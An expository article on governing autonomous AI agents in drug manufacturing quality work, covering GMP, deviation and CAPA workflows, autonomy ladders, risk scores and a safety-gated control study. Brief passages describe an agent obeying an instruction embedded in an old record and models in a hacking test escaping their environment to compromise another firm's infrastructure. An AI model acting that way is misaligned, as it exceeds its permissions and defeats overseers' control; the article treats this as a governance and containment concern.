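# Autonomous AI agents in drug manufacturing and quality work: setting limits, detecting drift and assigning responsibility

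## How drug quality is controlled, and what an AI agent adds

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a given goal by planning, retrieving information and using tools over several steps. Drug makers are beginning to use agents in production and in the quality departments that decide whether a batch of medicine can be sold. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These agents are moving into quality work that calls for judgment, such as finding out why a batch went wrong.

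All such work falls under Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making medicines. In the US they are called CGMP, where the C stands for "current" and means that firms must keep their methods up to date. The main US text is *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, enforces the rules and inspects plants around the world. According to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, the law treats any drug from a non-compliant firm as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug.

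### One batch, from recipe to release

A batch of two million tablets begins with the master production record, the approved recipe for one product at one batch size. The record contains the ingredients and their weights, the manufacturing instructions, the tests and specifications, and the yield range outside which the firm must investigate. eCFR's *Master production and control records* requires one person to sign it by hand and a second person to independently check and sign it. Its procedures and specifications also need approval from the quality unit, the part of the firm with responsibility and authority under US rules to approve or reject materials, procedures and batches.

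Ingredients stay in quarantine until the quality unit releases them. Operators then weigh them out, and a second person checks each container's weight and label. If automated equipment does the weighing, one person is enough. The eCFR text also lets a machine replace one of the two people for adding ingredients, calculating yields and logging equipment cleaning. In each case, a person still verifies what the machine did.

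As production runs, operators fill in the batch record, a copy of the master record to which they add dates, equipment, actual weights, test results and the names of the people who carried out and checked each significant step. *From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026), a paper from the software vendor MasterControl, puts these records at more than 100 pages each and their quality review at about three hours. At that rate, a mid-sized plant making 100 batches a month would spend about 3,600 hours a year on review, which largely explains the interest in automating it.

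Staff also test the tablets while the press is running, for weight and for the time they take to disintegrate. Suppose that for twenty minutes the tablets come out heavier than the limit allows. That is a deviation, a recorded departure from an approved procedure, limit or expected result. Rombach and colleagues set out what usually follows:

1. Staff record the deviation and classify its severity.
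2. They contain the problem, here by setting aside the tablets from those twenty minutes.
3. Investigators look for the root cause, often with a set method such as "5 Whys", in which they keep asking why until they get past the symptom. The cause might be a worn part in the press.
4. Someone proposes a CAPA (corrective and preventive action), the formal remedy that a firm opens after it finds a problem. Replacing the part corrects the fault; a shorter maintenance interval should prevent the next one.
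5. A designated approver accepts or rejects the CAPA. The person who investigated the deviation may not be the one who approves it.
6. The firm carries out the CAPA, checks later that it worked, and closes the case with a complete, tamper-proof history of who did what.

Under eCFR's *Production record review*, a firm that finds an unexplained discrepancy in one batch must also investigate other batches and products that the same fault may have affected, even if it has already shipped some of them.

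Meanwhile the laboratory tests a sample of the finished tablets for the identity and strength of the active ingredient. A batch that fails its specifications cannot be released as it is. If a batch passes, its release still depends on the paperwork. In the United States the quality unit must first review and approve all the production and control records. In the European Union a named individual, the Qualified Person, must certify each batch before release. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) allows this person to delegate many of the underlying checks to trained staff, but not the certification. It also allows the Qualified Person to certify a batch like this one, which has had an unexpected deviation, if the product meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds the effect on quality, safety and efficacy negligible. A mistake in the investigation, such as a severity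 set too low or a root cause wrongly identified, can therefore affect the release decision.

### Why a firm cannot test quality into a batch

A laboratory test usually destroys the tablet, so manufacturers test only a sample. FDA gives the example of 100 tablets tested from a batch of 2 million. If a fraction *p* of the tablets is defective, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no defective tablets is close to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the batch were defective, or 20,000 tablets, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 37% of the time.

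Testing a sample is even less reliable for injections, where a single contaminated vial can do serious harm. FDA's guidance on sterile manufacturing gives the example of a lot of 10,000 units in which 0.1%, or ten units, are contaminated. A sterility test on 20 units has a 98% chance of passing that lot. Even if one unit in ten were contaminated, the test would miss the problem about one time in ten. To have a 95% chance of detecting the contamination in the first example, the firm would need to test, and therefore destroy, roughly a quarter of the lot. FDA staff pointed out in a notice on sterility testing that only destroying every unit could demonstrate absolute sterility. Assurance therefore comes mainly from validating the process, with testing in support.

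Validation means documented evidence that a process or system does what its intended use requires. For manufacturing, FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides the work into three stages. The firm first designs the process, using what it learned in development about the sources of variation. It then qualifies the process by showing that the actual equipment can repeatedly make acceptable product at commercial scale. Finally, it collects data throughout routine production to confirm that the process remains under control. The EU's definition, which FDA quotes in its training slides, is documented evidence that a process, when operated within established parameters, performs "effectively and reproducibly".

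Testing 100 tablets is informative about the other 1,999,900 when there is good reason to think they were all made the same way. Validation provides that reason, but only while the plant runs the validated process. GMP therefore emphasizes written procedures and requires operators to record and justify any departure from them. For the same reason, firms have change control, the formal assessment and approval of any change to a validated process or system. Materials, equipment, staff and procedures all change over the life of a product, and FDA expects the manufacturer to keep the process under control throughout.

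None of this works if the records are unreliable, since the people who release a batch were mostly not present when others made it. The usual standard is called ALCOA+, which *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments* (Niazi, 2025) defines as data that are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate, complete, consistent, enduring and available. "Attributable" means that a reader can tell who made an entry, and "contemporaneous" means that the person made it at the time, not later from memory.

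### Four kinds of automation

Drug plants have used automation for decades. The eCFR text permits any "automatic, mechanical, or electronic equipment", including computers, that performs its function satisfactorily. The firm must check the equipment under a written programme, let only authorised staff change the master records, and verify the computer's inputs and outputs. How often it verifies them depends on the system's complexity and reliability. This provision covers very different kinds of machinery, four of which matter here.

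The simplest form of automation is a fixed control loop. In a dryer, for example, a sensor reads the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with a set value and uses a formula to calculate how far to open the steam valve. An engineer wrote the formula and can work out on paper how the controller will respond to any series of readings.

A static model is a trained model whose parameters do not change while it is in use. On a filling line, for example, a camera photographs each vial, the model scores the image for cracks or floating particles, and the line ejects every vial whose score is too high. The model learned its scoring rule from example images, so an engineer cannot simply read the rule. But because the task is narrow and the same image gives the same score, the firm can test the model by running thousands of vials with known defects past the camera and counting the errors.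 According to Niazi, regulators prefer "locked" models like this one, with an update plan that the firm fixes in advance, and are sceptical of models that keep learning in use.

A language model that drafts text is a different sort of tool. An investigator gives it the facts of a deviation and gets back a summary or a proposed CAPA, which may be worded differently each time. Rombach and colleagues warn of perfectly formatted severity classifications that are factually wrong, and of grammatically flawless CAPAs that don't address the root cause. But nothing happens in the plant or in the quality system until a person reads the draft and acts on it, and that person also decides what to look at next.

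With an agent, the software takes over that last part. Suppose a firm gives an agent the goal of investigating the heavy tablets. The language model receives the goal and a list of available tools, and outputs a first action, such as requesting the batch record. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs the next action, and this repeats until it marks the task as finished. By then the agent may have searched old deviations, opened the maintenance log, classified the deviation as major, put a second batch on hold and entered a CAPA proposal in the quality system. No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. Rombach and colleagues point out that in common agent designs, the model receives the firm's procedure as part of its plain-language instructions, and its interpretation of them determines what happens next.

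The path can therefore vary between runs. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next, and the software often picks at random among the likely options. One early difference, such as opening the maintenance log before the old deviations, changes the input to every later step. Freezing the model's parameters does not remove this variation, or the variation that arises because the records the agent retrieves change from week to week.

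Software labels such as "agentic" are a poor guide to which kind of system a firm has bought. Agarwal and colleagues use the term for a workflow that converts paper batch records into structured data. The software splits the record into pieces, uses a language model to extract each piece into a preset format, merges the results and runs a series of checks. Programmers set these steps in advance, so by the distinction drawn here it is much closer to a drafting tool inside a fixed script than to an agent. On one example record, it preserved every calculation and unit but achieved only 79% accuracy on individual fields. Such transcription errors are a real problem in a GMP record, but they are much easier to contain than a wrong action in a live quality system.

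Rombach and colleagues argue that language models pose a problem that existing workflow software, which has long kept people to a procedure, does not solve. Such software was designed for human workers, whose judgment the firm trusts and verifies afterwards, and for scripts, whose output anyone can compare with a specification. A language model is neither. The software can confirm that a severity classification exists and has the right format, but not that it is correct. I find this a mostly convincing answer to the objection that none of this is new because human investigators also take different paths through the same case and GMP has always managed to live with them.

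People vary too, but a firm can train an investigator, question her about a strange conclusion and hold her responsible for what she signs, and GMP relies on all three.

Testing an agent raises the same sampling problem as testing tablets. If an agent skips a required approval in one run out of a hundred, a firm that tests it on 100 cases has about a 37% chance of seeing no such run. Manufacturers addressed this for tablets by holding the process constant and validating it, but an agent's process varies. The agent must also do more than usually reach the right answer, because in regulated work a violation counts as a finding even when someone catches it, as Rombach and colleagues stress. An agent that names the correct root cause but closes the case without the required approval still puts the firm in breach.

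A firm that wants to use an agent for this work therefore has three questions to settle. What are the limits on the process settings the agent may change and the entries it may make in quality records? How does the firm know that those limits hold, both before first use and months later, when materials, software and staff habits have changed? Who is responsible for the result when the limits do not hold?

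## Degrees of autonomy, and what agents do in drug firms today

How strict those limits must be depends on the agent's autonomy, meaning what it is allowed to do without a person's involvement. An agent that drafts a CAPA and leaves it for an investigator has little autonomy. The same agent has more if the firm lets it open the CAPA in the quality system and assign the work, even though the model is no more capable and its proposals are no better.

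Autonomy is different from capability, which is what a system can technically do. In a trade-press essay, *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority*, Drapeau (2026) points out that a firm does not have to let an agent classify a deviation, change its record or open a CAPA, even if it can.

Accuracy is also separate from autonomy. FDA uses AI to black out companies' confidential information in documents it releases to the public, and its officials put the accuracy at 98%, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a 2026 conference. The figure gives an idea of how many mistakes to expect, but whether a mistake exposes a trade secret depends on whether somebody checks the document before it goes out.

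Agents can have different degrees of autonomy even when a human is kept in the loop. Drapeau compares two workflows that both include a person. In one, the software gathers the facts, a person decides, and the software carries out the decision. In the other, the software gathers and interprets the facts, decides and acts, and a person approves at the end. By the time that person sees anything, most of the choices have been made.

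### Six functions in one deviation record

Drapeau divides what an agent may do into six functions. The last column of this table applies them to the twenty minutes of overweight tablets.

| Function | What the agent does | With the heavy tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Retrieves or monitors information | Pulls earlier deviations on the same press |
| Interpret | Assigns meaning to information | Identifies a worn part as a possible recurring fault |
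| Recommend | Proposes an action | Proposes a CAPA: replace the part and service the press more often |
| Decide | Selects an outcome | Classifies the deviation as major |
| Execute | Changes the state of a regulated workflow | Opens the CAPA and assigns the tasks |
| Approve | Makes an accountable GMP determination | Accepts that the CAPA worked and closes the case |

A firm might list a system in its software inventory as "AI used in CAPA management". Drapeau calls such a label nearly useless for governance because it could cover any row of the table. The rows differ legally as well as in risk. For example, an investigator may be allowed to recommend a CAPA but not to approve its closure.

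Even an agent that only observes makes choices. Suppose it searches ten years of deviations and returns five that resemble the heavy tablets. It has to decide what counts as similar. If it leaves out a sixth case, in which an operator described the same fault in different words, the investigator receives a sound analysis of incomplete evidence. Drapeau points out that in such cases the model has not made anything up, but it has selected the evidence, and nobody may notice that it made a choice.

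### The VITAL ladder

A firm with many AI systems also needs a way to rank them. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a scale of ten levels. They work at the drug maker AstraZeneca, the clinical-research company IQVIA, the chip maker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine. They built the scale for clinical development, the testing of new drugs in people, and drew on 113 published sources and interviews with 18 specialists. Their examples come from running trials, so the right-hand column here applies each level to the heavy tablets.

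| Level | What the system does | With the heavy tablets |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Retrieves information | Finds the maintenance log |
| A2 | Summarises without judging | Condenses the batch record to a page |
| A3 | Surfaces patterns without ranking them | Shows how tablet weight has varied on this press |
| A4 | Applies fixed, transparent rules | Sets the severity from a table of weight limits |
| A5 | Recommends; a person decides | Proposes a CAPA and gives reasons |
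| A6 | Recommends in the light of changing context | Ranks several CAPAs by spare parts, staffing and production schedule |
| A7 | Executes pre-approved actions within a set scope | Opens the CAPA and assigns standard tasks |
| A8 | Plans how to reach a goal and carries out the steps | Runs the investigation from first search to tracking closure |
| A9 | Trades competing objectives against each other | Balances press downtime against the risk of more heavy tablets |
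| A10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Rewrites its severity rules as cases accumulate |

The ladder and the six functions don't always rank authority in the same order. Drapeau treats deciding as a step beyond recommending. On the ladder, a system that classifies deviations by fixed rules is at A4, one level below a system that only recommends. Burugupalli and colleagues have in mind transparent thresholds that anyone can check, which is a fair reason to worry less. But if the classification takes effect automatically, a deviation that the rule marks as minor may never get a full investigation, whereas a person can ignore a bad recommendation. The ladder also has no separate level for approval.

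### From a level to a risk score

The level, A, is only a starting point. An assessor multiplies it by three further numbers to get the risk score R:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

| Multiplier | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | – |
| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to understand or contest | – |
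| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Bears on which patients are eligible | Direct care or a safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is Low risk, 5 to just under 10 is Moderate, 10 to just under 20 is High, 20 to just under 35 is Very High, and anything above 35 is Critical. The class determines how much testing, documentation and monitoring the system needs. Assessors score the system before they count any safeguards, so a plan to have a person review the output does not lower R. The firm counts that review later, when it assesses the remaining risk.

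An agent that only recommends a CAPA for the heavy tablets is at A5. An investigator can discard a bad recommendation, so reversibility is 1.0. The agent gives its reasons, but a reviewer cannot fully reconstruct how it weighed the evidence, so transparency is 1.25. A poor CAPA could let the fault return, which would affect patients only indirectly, so patient impact is also 1.25. The score is 5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 7.8, or Moderate.

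If the firm lets the agent open the CAPA and assign the tasks, the agent is at A7. The firm can cancel a CAPA, but maintenance staff may already have altered the press, so the reversibility factor rises to 1.25. The score becomes 7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 13.7, or High. Even if opening a CAPA were perfectly reversible, the score would be 10.9, which is still High.

The result is sensible, but it depends on which level the assessor assigns to an agent that plans its own work. An agent investigating the heavy tablets chooses its own searches and tools, which fits the description of A8, even if it only produces a recommendation. At A8 it would score 12.5 and move up to High. Burugupalli and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They place a system that analyses disease data at A8 because it breaks down an objective and coordinates tools, although it has read-only access to the data and people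 approve its results. They place another of their systems, which proposes remedies for slow trial enrolment, at A6, although it also breaks down tasks and chooses tools as it goes. The ladder combines how a system works with what effects it may have, and an agent's level can differ by several steps depending on which of these the assessor uses.

The multipliers are also illustrative. Burugupalli and colleagues chose them to spread cases across the classes and did not derive them from data. When they rescored four clinical applications with smaller multipliers (1.1 and 1.25 instead of 1.25 and 1.5, and 2.0 instead of 3.0), three dropped a class. With slightly larger multipliers, none changed class. The smaller multipliers would give the two CAPA agents scores of about 6 and 9.3, making both Moderate, so the classification would no longer separate an agent that recommends from one that acts.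 The same clinical applications scored highest and lowest with every set of multipliers, so the score seems more useful for identifying extremes than for classifying cases near a boundary.

Where patients are directly affected, floor rules override the arithmetic:

- A patient multiplier of 1.5 makes the system at least High.
- A patient multiplier of 3 makes it at least Very High.
- A patient multiplier of 3 at level A7 or above makes it Critical.

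A simple retrieval tool used in direct patient care could score 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, which would count as Low without these rules, but the floor raises its rating to Very High.

It is hard to say which patient multiplier applies in a drug plant. Nobody there treats patients or selects them for a trial, but a contaminated injection can do serious harm. If a firm regards CAPAs for sterile products as safety-critical, the recommending agent is rated Very High and the agent that opens CAPAs is rated Critical, each two classes higher than before. The multiplier is therefore the most important choice in a manufacturer's calculation, and the published numbers are little help in making it. Burugupalli and colleagues accept that users in another regulated field would have to redefine the consequence scale and the thresholds.

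The paper also does not show that two assessors would put the same system in the same class. It describes a planned study of 12 to 18 months that would measure this for three to five agentic systems across at least two organisations, AstraZeneca and IQVIA.

### Nominal and effective autonomy

An agent's nominal autonomy covers the actions its normal workflow permits. Its effective autonomy covers whatever it could plausibly reach through its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed or an attacker compromised the system. Burugupalli and colleagues want assessors to base A on effective autonomy.

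Drapeau gives the example of a quality director who launches an agent, which could inherit the broad permissions the director's job requires. An agent told only to draft CAPAs is nominally at A5, but the director's account can also open them and assign tasks. If the agent has those permissions and misreads an instruction, or treats a sentence in an old deviation record as a command, no technical control prevents it from opening a CAPA. Its effective level is therefore at least A7, and its score is 13.7 instead of 7.8. Giving the agent a separate account with narrower permissions would bring its nominal and effective levels closer together.

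An incident outside the drug industry shows how wide the gap can be. Burugupalli and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 disclosure about an internal test of its models' hacking ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal proxy server, reached the wider internet and compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was testing for exactly this kind of skill, so the case is a poor guide to how often a deviation agent would do something similar. But it is good evidence that a firm cannot assume a test environment is sealed just because it was designed to be.

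Assessors have to judge which failures to count. If they counted every conceivable software flaw, almost any agent on a plant's network would be rated near the highest level of autonomy, and the levels would no longer distinguish one agent from another. Burugupalli and colleagues count only foreseeable failures. A login with more access than the agent needs is clearly foreseeable. An unknown flaw in a proxy server is harder to classify, although such a flaw became easier to foresee after the OpenAI incident.

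### What firms report and what vendors advertise

Most systems that drug firms themselves describe are in the lower or middle part of the ladder. Much of the public information comes from contract manufacturers, which make medicines for other companies. Writing in a personal capacity in Contract Pharma in May 2026, Gregory Kline, a lawyer at Thermo Fisher's pharma services group, listed batch-record preparation, deviation summaries and drafts of regulatory texts among these manufacturers' uses of AI. These are mostly A2 tasks.

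Fujifilm Biotechnologies' internal system, GenkiBot, drafts deviation records, coaches the experts who work on them and reviews patterns in root causes, according to Dagens' *A biopharma giant built its own chatbot*, which retells an interview with the firm's chief operating officer. The drafting is at A2 and the pattern review at about A3, unless GenkiBot also suggests which cause is right.

Catalent's Qai appears to go further, to A5 or A6. Pharma Manufacturing reported that the company built it to speed up the search for root causes and the development of CAPAs after deviations and complaints. The launch report has no figures on how often Qai finds the right cause.

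These firms may be ahead of the average. PharmaSource reports that in its survey with MasterControl, 24% of contract manufacturers had no AI and 54% were running pilots. That leaves about 22% beyond the pilot stage with AI of any kind, and the share using agents in routine production must be smaller. MasterControl sells software to this market, but it has no obvious interest in making adoption look low.

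Broader collections of cases contain little evidence of manufacturing agents either. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists applications that companies have discussed with regulators. The manufacturing entries include computer models of production processes, automated visual inspection, maintenance forecasts, predictions of shelf life from early test data, and robots that use deep learning to recognise objects in sterile areas. EMA describes none of them as an agent, but it does not claim that the list is complete, and some descriptions are very brief. The robots may well act without a person at each step, but that alone does not make them agents.

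*AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025), a collection of company case studies from the European industry association EFPIA, has four cases, none from manufacturing. They cover pathology images, synthetic trial data, quality oversight in research, and drug-safety literature. According to BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier*, early agent pilots were in medical writing, patient engagement and regulatory work.

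Burugupalli and colleagues tried out their framework on two working AstraZeneca systems, which are among the better-described agents in the industry. In the first, which analyses disease and treatment data, a planning component passes work to other components that define the patient group, query databases, run the statistics and write the report. People approve the research question, the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report. The second system ranks possible trial sites, and people make the final selection. Both are used in clinical development, and neither acts on its own results.

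Vendors describe products at a wider range of levels on the ladder. At the cautious end, InstantGMP (2026) sells what it calls agentic AI for searching quality records. A manager can ask for a year of deviations grouped by product, equipment and root cause, and the software returns an analysis using data from several modules. It does not create or approve records. Judged by its output, the software is at about A3, although it carries out several steps to produce the analysis.

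MasterControl's batch-record converter also gives people information and leaves quality decisions to them. Agarwal and colleagues report overall confidence scores between 82% and 89% in tests on three real records of 15 to 66 pages. The record with the top score had 79% field accuracy, so errors in about a fifth of the fields can occur even when the overall score is high. Processing that record took under six minutes.

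The software company Blue Mountain advertises much more autonomy. In a webinar notice, Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Compliance Meets Cognition*, it promises to show agents that detect equipment failures, open and link deviations, check for spare parts, trigger purchases and enrol staff in training. Such agents would be A7 or A8, and opening a deviation changes a GMP record. The company also promises human oversight. The notice refers to real-world examples but names no plant that uses the agents, so it is only weak evidence that any manufacturer does.

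None of these accounts describes a drug plant where an agent carries out GMP actions unattended, such as changing quality records, altering process settings or releasing batches. Some firms may do so without announcing it, and vague inventory labels would make such use hard to see even from inside the firm. But manufacturers have good reasons to hold back. Chander Badwal, head of digital quality at Thermo Fisher's pharma services business, said in a company-released interview in Contract Pharma that the industry is moving gradually towards agents, but that autonomous actions on validated records, release decisions or shipments can be hard to reverse. FDA's position is another deterrent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes the acting head of the agency's drug centre as saying that an expert in the quality unit must clear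 an AI agent's output before anyone acts on it. Taken literally, this rules out most unattended execution at A7 and above in US GMP work.

The nearest documented case involved neglect more than automation. In April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. When investigators asked why the firm had not validated its processes, staff replied that the AI agent had never identified the requirement, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*. Drafting documents involves a low level of autonomy, but because nobody properly checked the drafts, they became the firm's actual rules for making medicine. The AI therefore had far more influence than a drafting tool should have, which a score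 based on the software alone would not reflect.

### FDA's own agents

FDA also uses agents, and made them available to all employees on 1 December 2025 (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*). Its announcement lists the intended tasks as including meeting management, product reviews before approval, safety surveillance after approval, inspections and compliance. Use is voluntary. More than 70% of staff were already using Elsa, the agency's language-model tool, but that figure does not show how many use agents.

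In May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0, which lets staff use custom agents. It also merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into a platform called HALO, and began linking Elsa to it so that staff no longer have to upload documents by hand. According to FDA (2026), experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output. If they do, Elsa's nominal autonomy is modest, roughly that of a system that recommends. The link to HALO still increases how much confidential company data an agent could reach if a control failed.

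A separate system from an outside firm, ThinkTrends, processes large numbers of reports of suspected side effects, according to *ThinkTrends’ Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA* (Deswal, 2026). Processing could mean anything from sorting the reports for a human reader to deciding which ones deserve attention, and the second would be much higher on Drapeau's list.

None of this is GMP work, since FDA does not make medicines. It matters to manufacturers because the agency also uses AI to plan inspections, as Skadden reports, and so may use it to choose which plants to visit. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (December 2025) described the quality controls on the agency's internal AI as murky. By July 2026, turnover among senior officials had also made the pace of the AI programme uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

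## Limits on a manufacturing process that an agent steers

Manufacturing settings had limits long before anyone considered letting an agent choose them. For example, before a press makes tablets, a dryer removes water from damp grains of mixed powder. If the dryer runs too hot, some of the active ingredient breaks down into an impurity. If the grains tumble for too long, they wear away to dust. A firm that wants an agent to choose the dryer's temperature can start from the ranges it already has.

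### Five kinds of limit

Suppose the dryer normally runs at 75°C, with granulate that starts at 20% moisture.

| Limit | Meaning | For the dryer |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | The value the controller aims for | 75°C |
| Normal operating range | The band in which the plant routinely runs | 72–78°C |
| Proven acceptable range | The range of one setting that gives acceptable material while everything else stays constant | 60–100°C at 20% moisture |
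| Design space | The combinations of inputs and settings that the firm has shown to assure quality | A maximum temperature that depends on the moisture |
| Established conditions | The legally binding information in the product's registration | Possibly the temperature limits, the order of steps and the method of control |

ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, defines proven acceptable range and design space in a guideline that FDA publishes as Q8(R2). A firm proposes a design space and the regulator approves it. After that, moving a setting counts as a change only if the setting leaves the space, which normally starts a formal regulatory procedure. The set point should lie well inside the space, in what BioPharm International's *Essentials Establishing and Using Design Space* calls safe and robust operating regions.

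Unlike the other four, established conditions are a legal category and need not be ranges. Under ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), any change to one requires a submission to the regulator. Riskier changes need approval in advance, and others need only a notification. Established conditions can include elements of the control strategy, the planned set of controls on materials, equipment and process. Replacing the dryer's controller with an agent could therefore require a submission even if the agent never leaves the design space.

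### Why separate ranges can admit a bad combination

A proven acceptable range holds only while everything else stays constant. Suppose the impurity in the dried granulate, as a percentage, follows this formula:

impurity = (T − 50) × (M − 10) / 500

Here T is the temperature in °C, M is the initial moisture in percent, and the impurity limit is 1%. The formula is invented, but the guideline plots the same kind of interaction between temperature and moisture in a dryer.

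At the usual drying temperature of 75°C and moisture of 20%, the impurity is 0.5%. When the firm's chemists raise only the temperature, the impurity reaches the 1% limit at 100°C. When they raise only the moisture, it reaches the limit at 30% moisture. But a batch that starts at 30% moisture and dries at 100°C ends up with 2% impurity, although each value is within its own proven range.

FDA therefore states that a combination of proven acceptable ranges does not constitute a design space. In this example, the design space is the region within the tested ranges where (T − 50) × (M − 10) is at most 500. At 20% moisture the dryer may run at up to 100°C, but at 30% only up to 75°C.

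A firm can also choose a smaller rectangle that fits entirely under the curve, such as temperatures up to 85°C and moisture up to 24%. This excludes some good settings but is easier to operate. The guideline gives an example with two granulation parameters that affect how well a tablet dissolves. In the curved version, the second parameter may go as high as 1.5 when the first is 46. The rectangular version caps the second parameter at 1.1 but allows any value of the first from 44 to 53.

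When an agent steers the process, the choice determines what the software has to check. Comparing each setting with its own minimum and maximum is enough for the rectangle, but not for a box made of proven acceptable ranges. Operators who have run a dryer near 75°C for years may never approach the bad corner of that box. An optimiser is more likely to reach it. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most profitable operating point is often at or near a limit.

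### How predictive control adjusts a process

Automatic adjustment within limits is nothing new. The same guideline describes manufacturing processes that are adjustable within the design space and use feedback from measurements during production. The most established advanced method is model predictive control, which Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, explain in detail. In the dryer it would work as follows:

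1. Sensors measure the current state, such as the temperature and moisture.
2. A mathematical model predicts how that state would develop under a candidate series of future settings.
3. An optimiser looks for the series with the lowest cost, for instance in energy and drying time, among those that keep every predicted state within the limits.
4. The controller applies only the first setting in the best series.
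5. At the next measurement, the whole calculation starts again.

In symbols, the controller chooses the settings u₀ to u_{N−1} that

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + F(x_N)

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and g(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0.

Here x is the state of the process, f is the model, g contains the limits, ℓ is the penalty for each step, and F is a penalty on the final predicted state. An engineer can read and challenge each of these. Solving the problem again at every measurement corrects many small errors, but performance can still deteriorate badly if the model is wrong. Very detailed models can also take too long to solve in real time, which is one reason batch plants still mostly follow hand-tuned recipes with simple controllers.

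A policy trained by reinforcement learning computes a setting directly from the measured state. During training, the software tries many actions, usually in a simulation, and adjusts its parameters to raise a score. Limits are typically included as penalties in that score. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard methods satisfy constraints only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems. A policy that makes 99 very clean batches and one with 2% impurity has a low average impurity, but the firm cannot sell the bad batch.

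A language model receives the limits as text, like the rest of its instructions, so nothing in its computation guarantees that its proposals will stay within them.

In both cases, something outside the agent has to enforce the limits. One option is to leave the existing controller in charge of the valves and let the agent choose only the set points. Bloor and colleagues describe such a design, with a learned scheduler above a predictive controller. Another option is a gate, a fixed check that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes.

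### A distillation column with and without a gate

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, combined the two in a simulation of a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it so that the lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. The target for the light component was 99% of the top product and 1% of the bottom product. Any adjustment that corrects one product's purity also disturbs the other's, which makes this column a standard difficult test.

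Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

- **Fixed controllers:** ordinary feedback loops pursue the two purity targets, which never change.
- **Predictive control:** a model predictive controller replaces those loops. It uses a linear model, which is accurate only near one operating point.
- **Ungated agent:** every five minutes a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives the purities, flows and accumulated error and returns two new purity targets with a reason. Simple rules reject impossible targets, and the predictive controller pursues the rest.
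- **Gated agent:** this is the same agent, but each proposal must also pass a gate.

The gate copies the current state of the simulated column and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets, assuming the feed stays constant. It then checks the outcome against nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid levels at the two ends of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators. If the copy breaches any constraint, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last target it accepted, and logs which constraint failed and by how much. If it has no accepted target to keep, the run ends. No part of the gate learns, so anyone with the simulation and the list of constraints can reproduce its decisions.

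Rosenthal measured the purities' total deviation from their targets over an hour at 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition. When the column started away from its targets, the ungated agent had a 95th-percentile error of 58.6, compared with 162.1 for predictive control. A plausible reason is that the linear model is inaccurate far from its operating point, whereas the agent can keep choosing new targets on the way.

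This advantage is less certain than it looks, because about 416 of the agent's 800 runs in this half of the experiment collapsed before the end. The comparison also left out a nonlinear predictive controller, which would have been harder to beat.

The result reversed when the column started on target and the feed then changed. The ungated agent's 95th-percentile error was 3.90, about ten times as large as the 0.38 for predictive control, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 16 times. This result is the more relevant one for manufacturers because a validated drug plant mostly holds a process steady.

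Rosenthal reports results for all four arrangements at the column's normal operating point. The agent figures are medians of ten runs, and lower is better.

| Disturbance | Fixed controllers | Predictive control | Ungated agent | Gated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | Similar to ungated |
| Feed rate down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 |
| Light component in feed up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
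| Light component in feed down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The agent beats the fixed controllers in every row, but it has a predictive controller underneath it. When Rosenthal placed the agent directly above the fixed controllers instead, it did worse than those controllers alone in all four cases.

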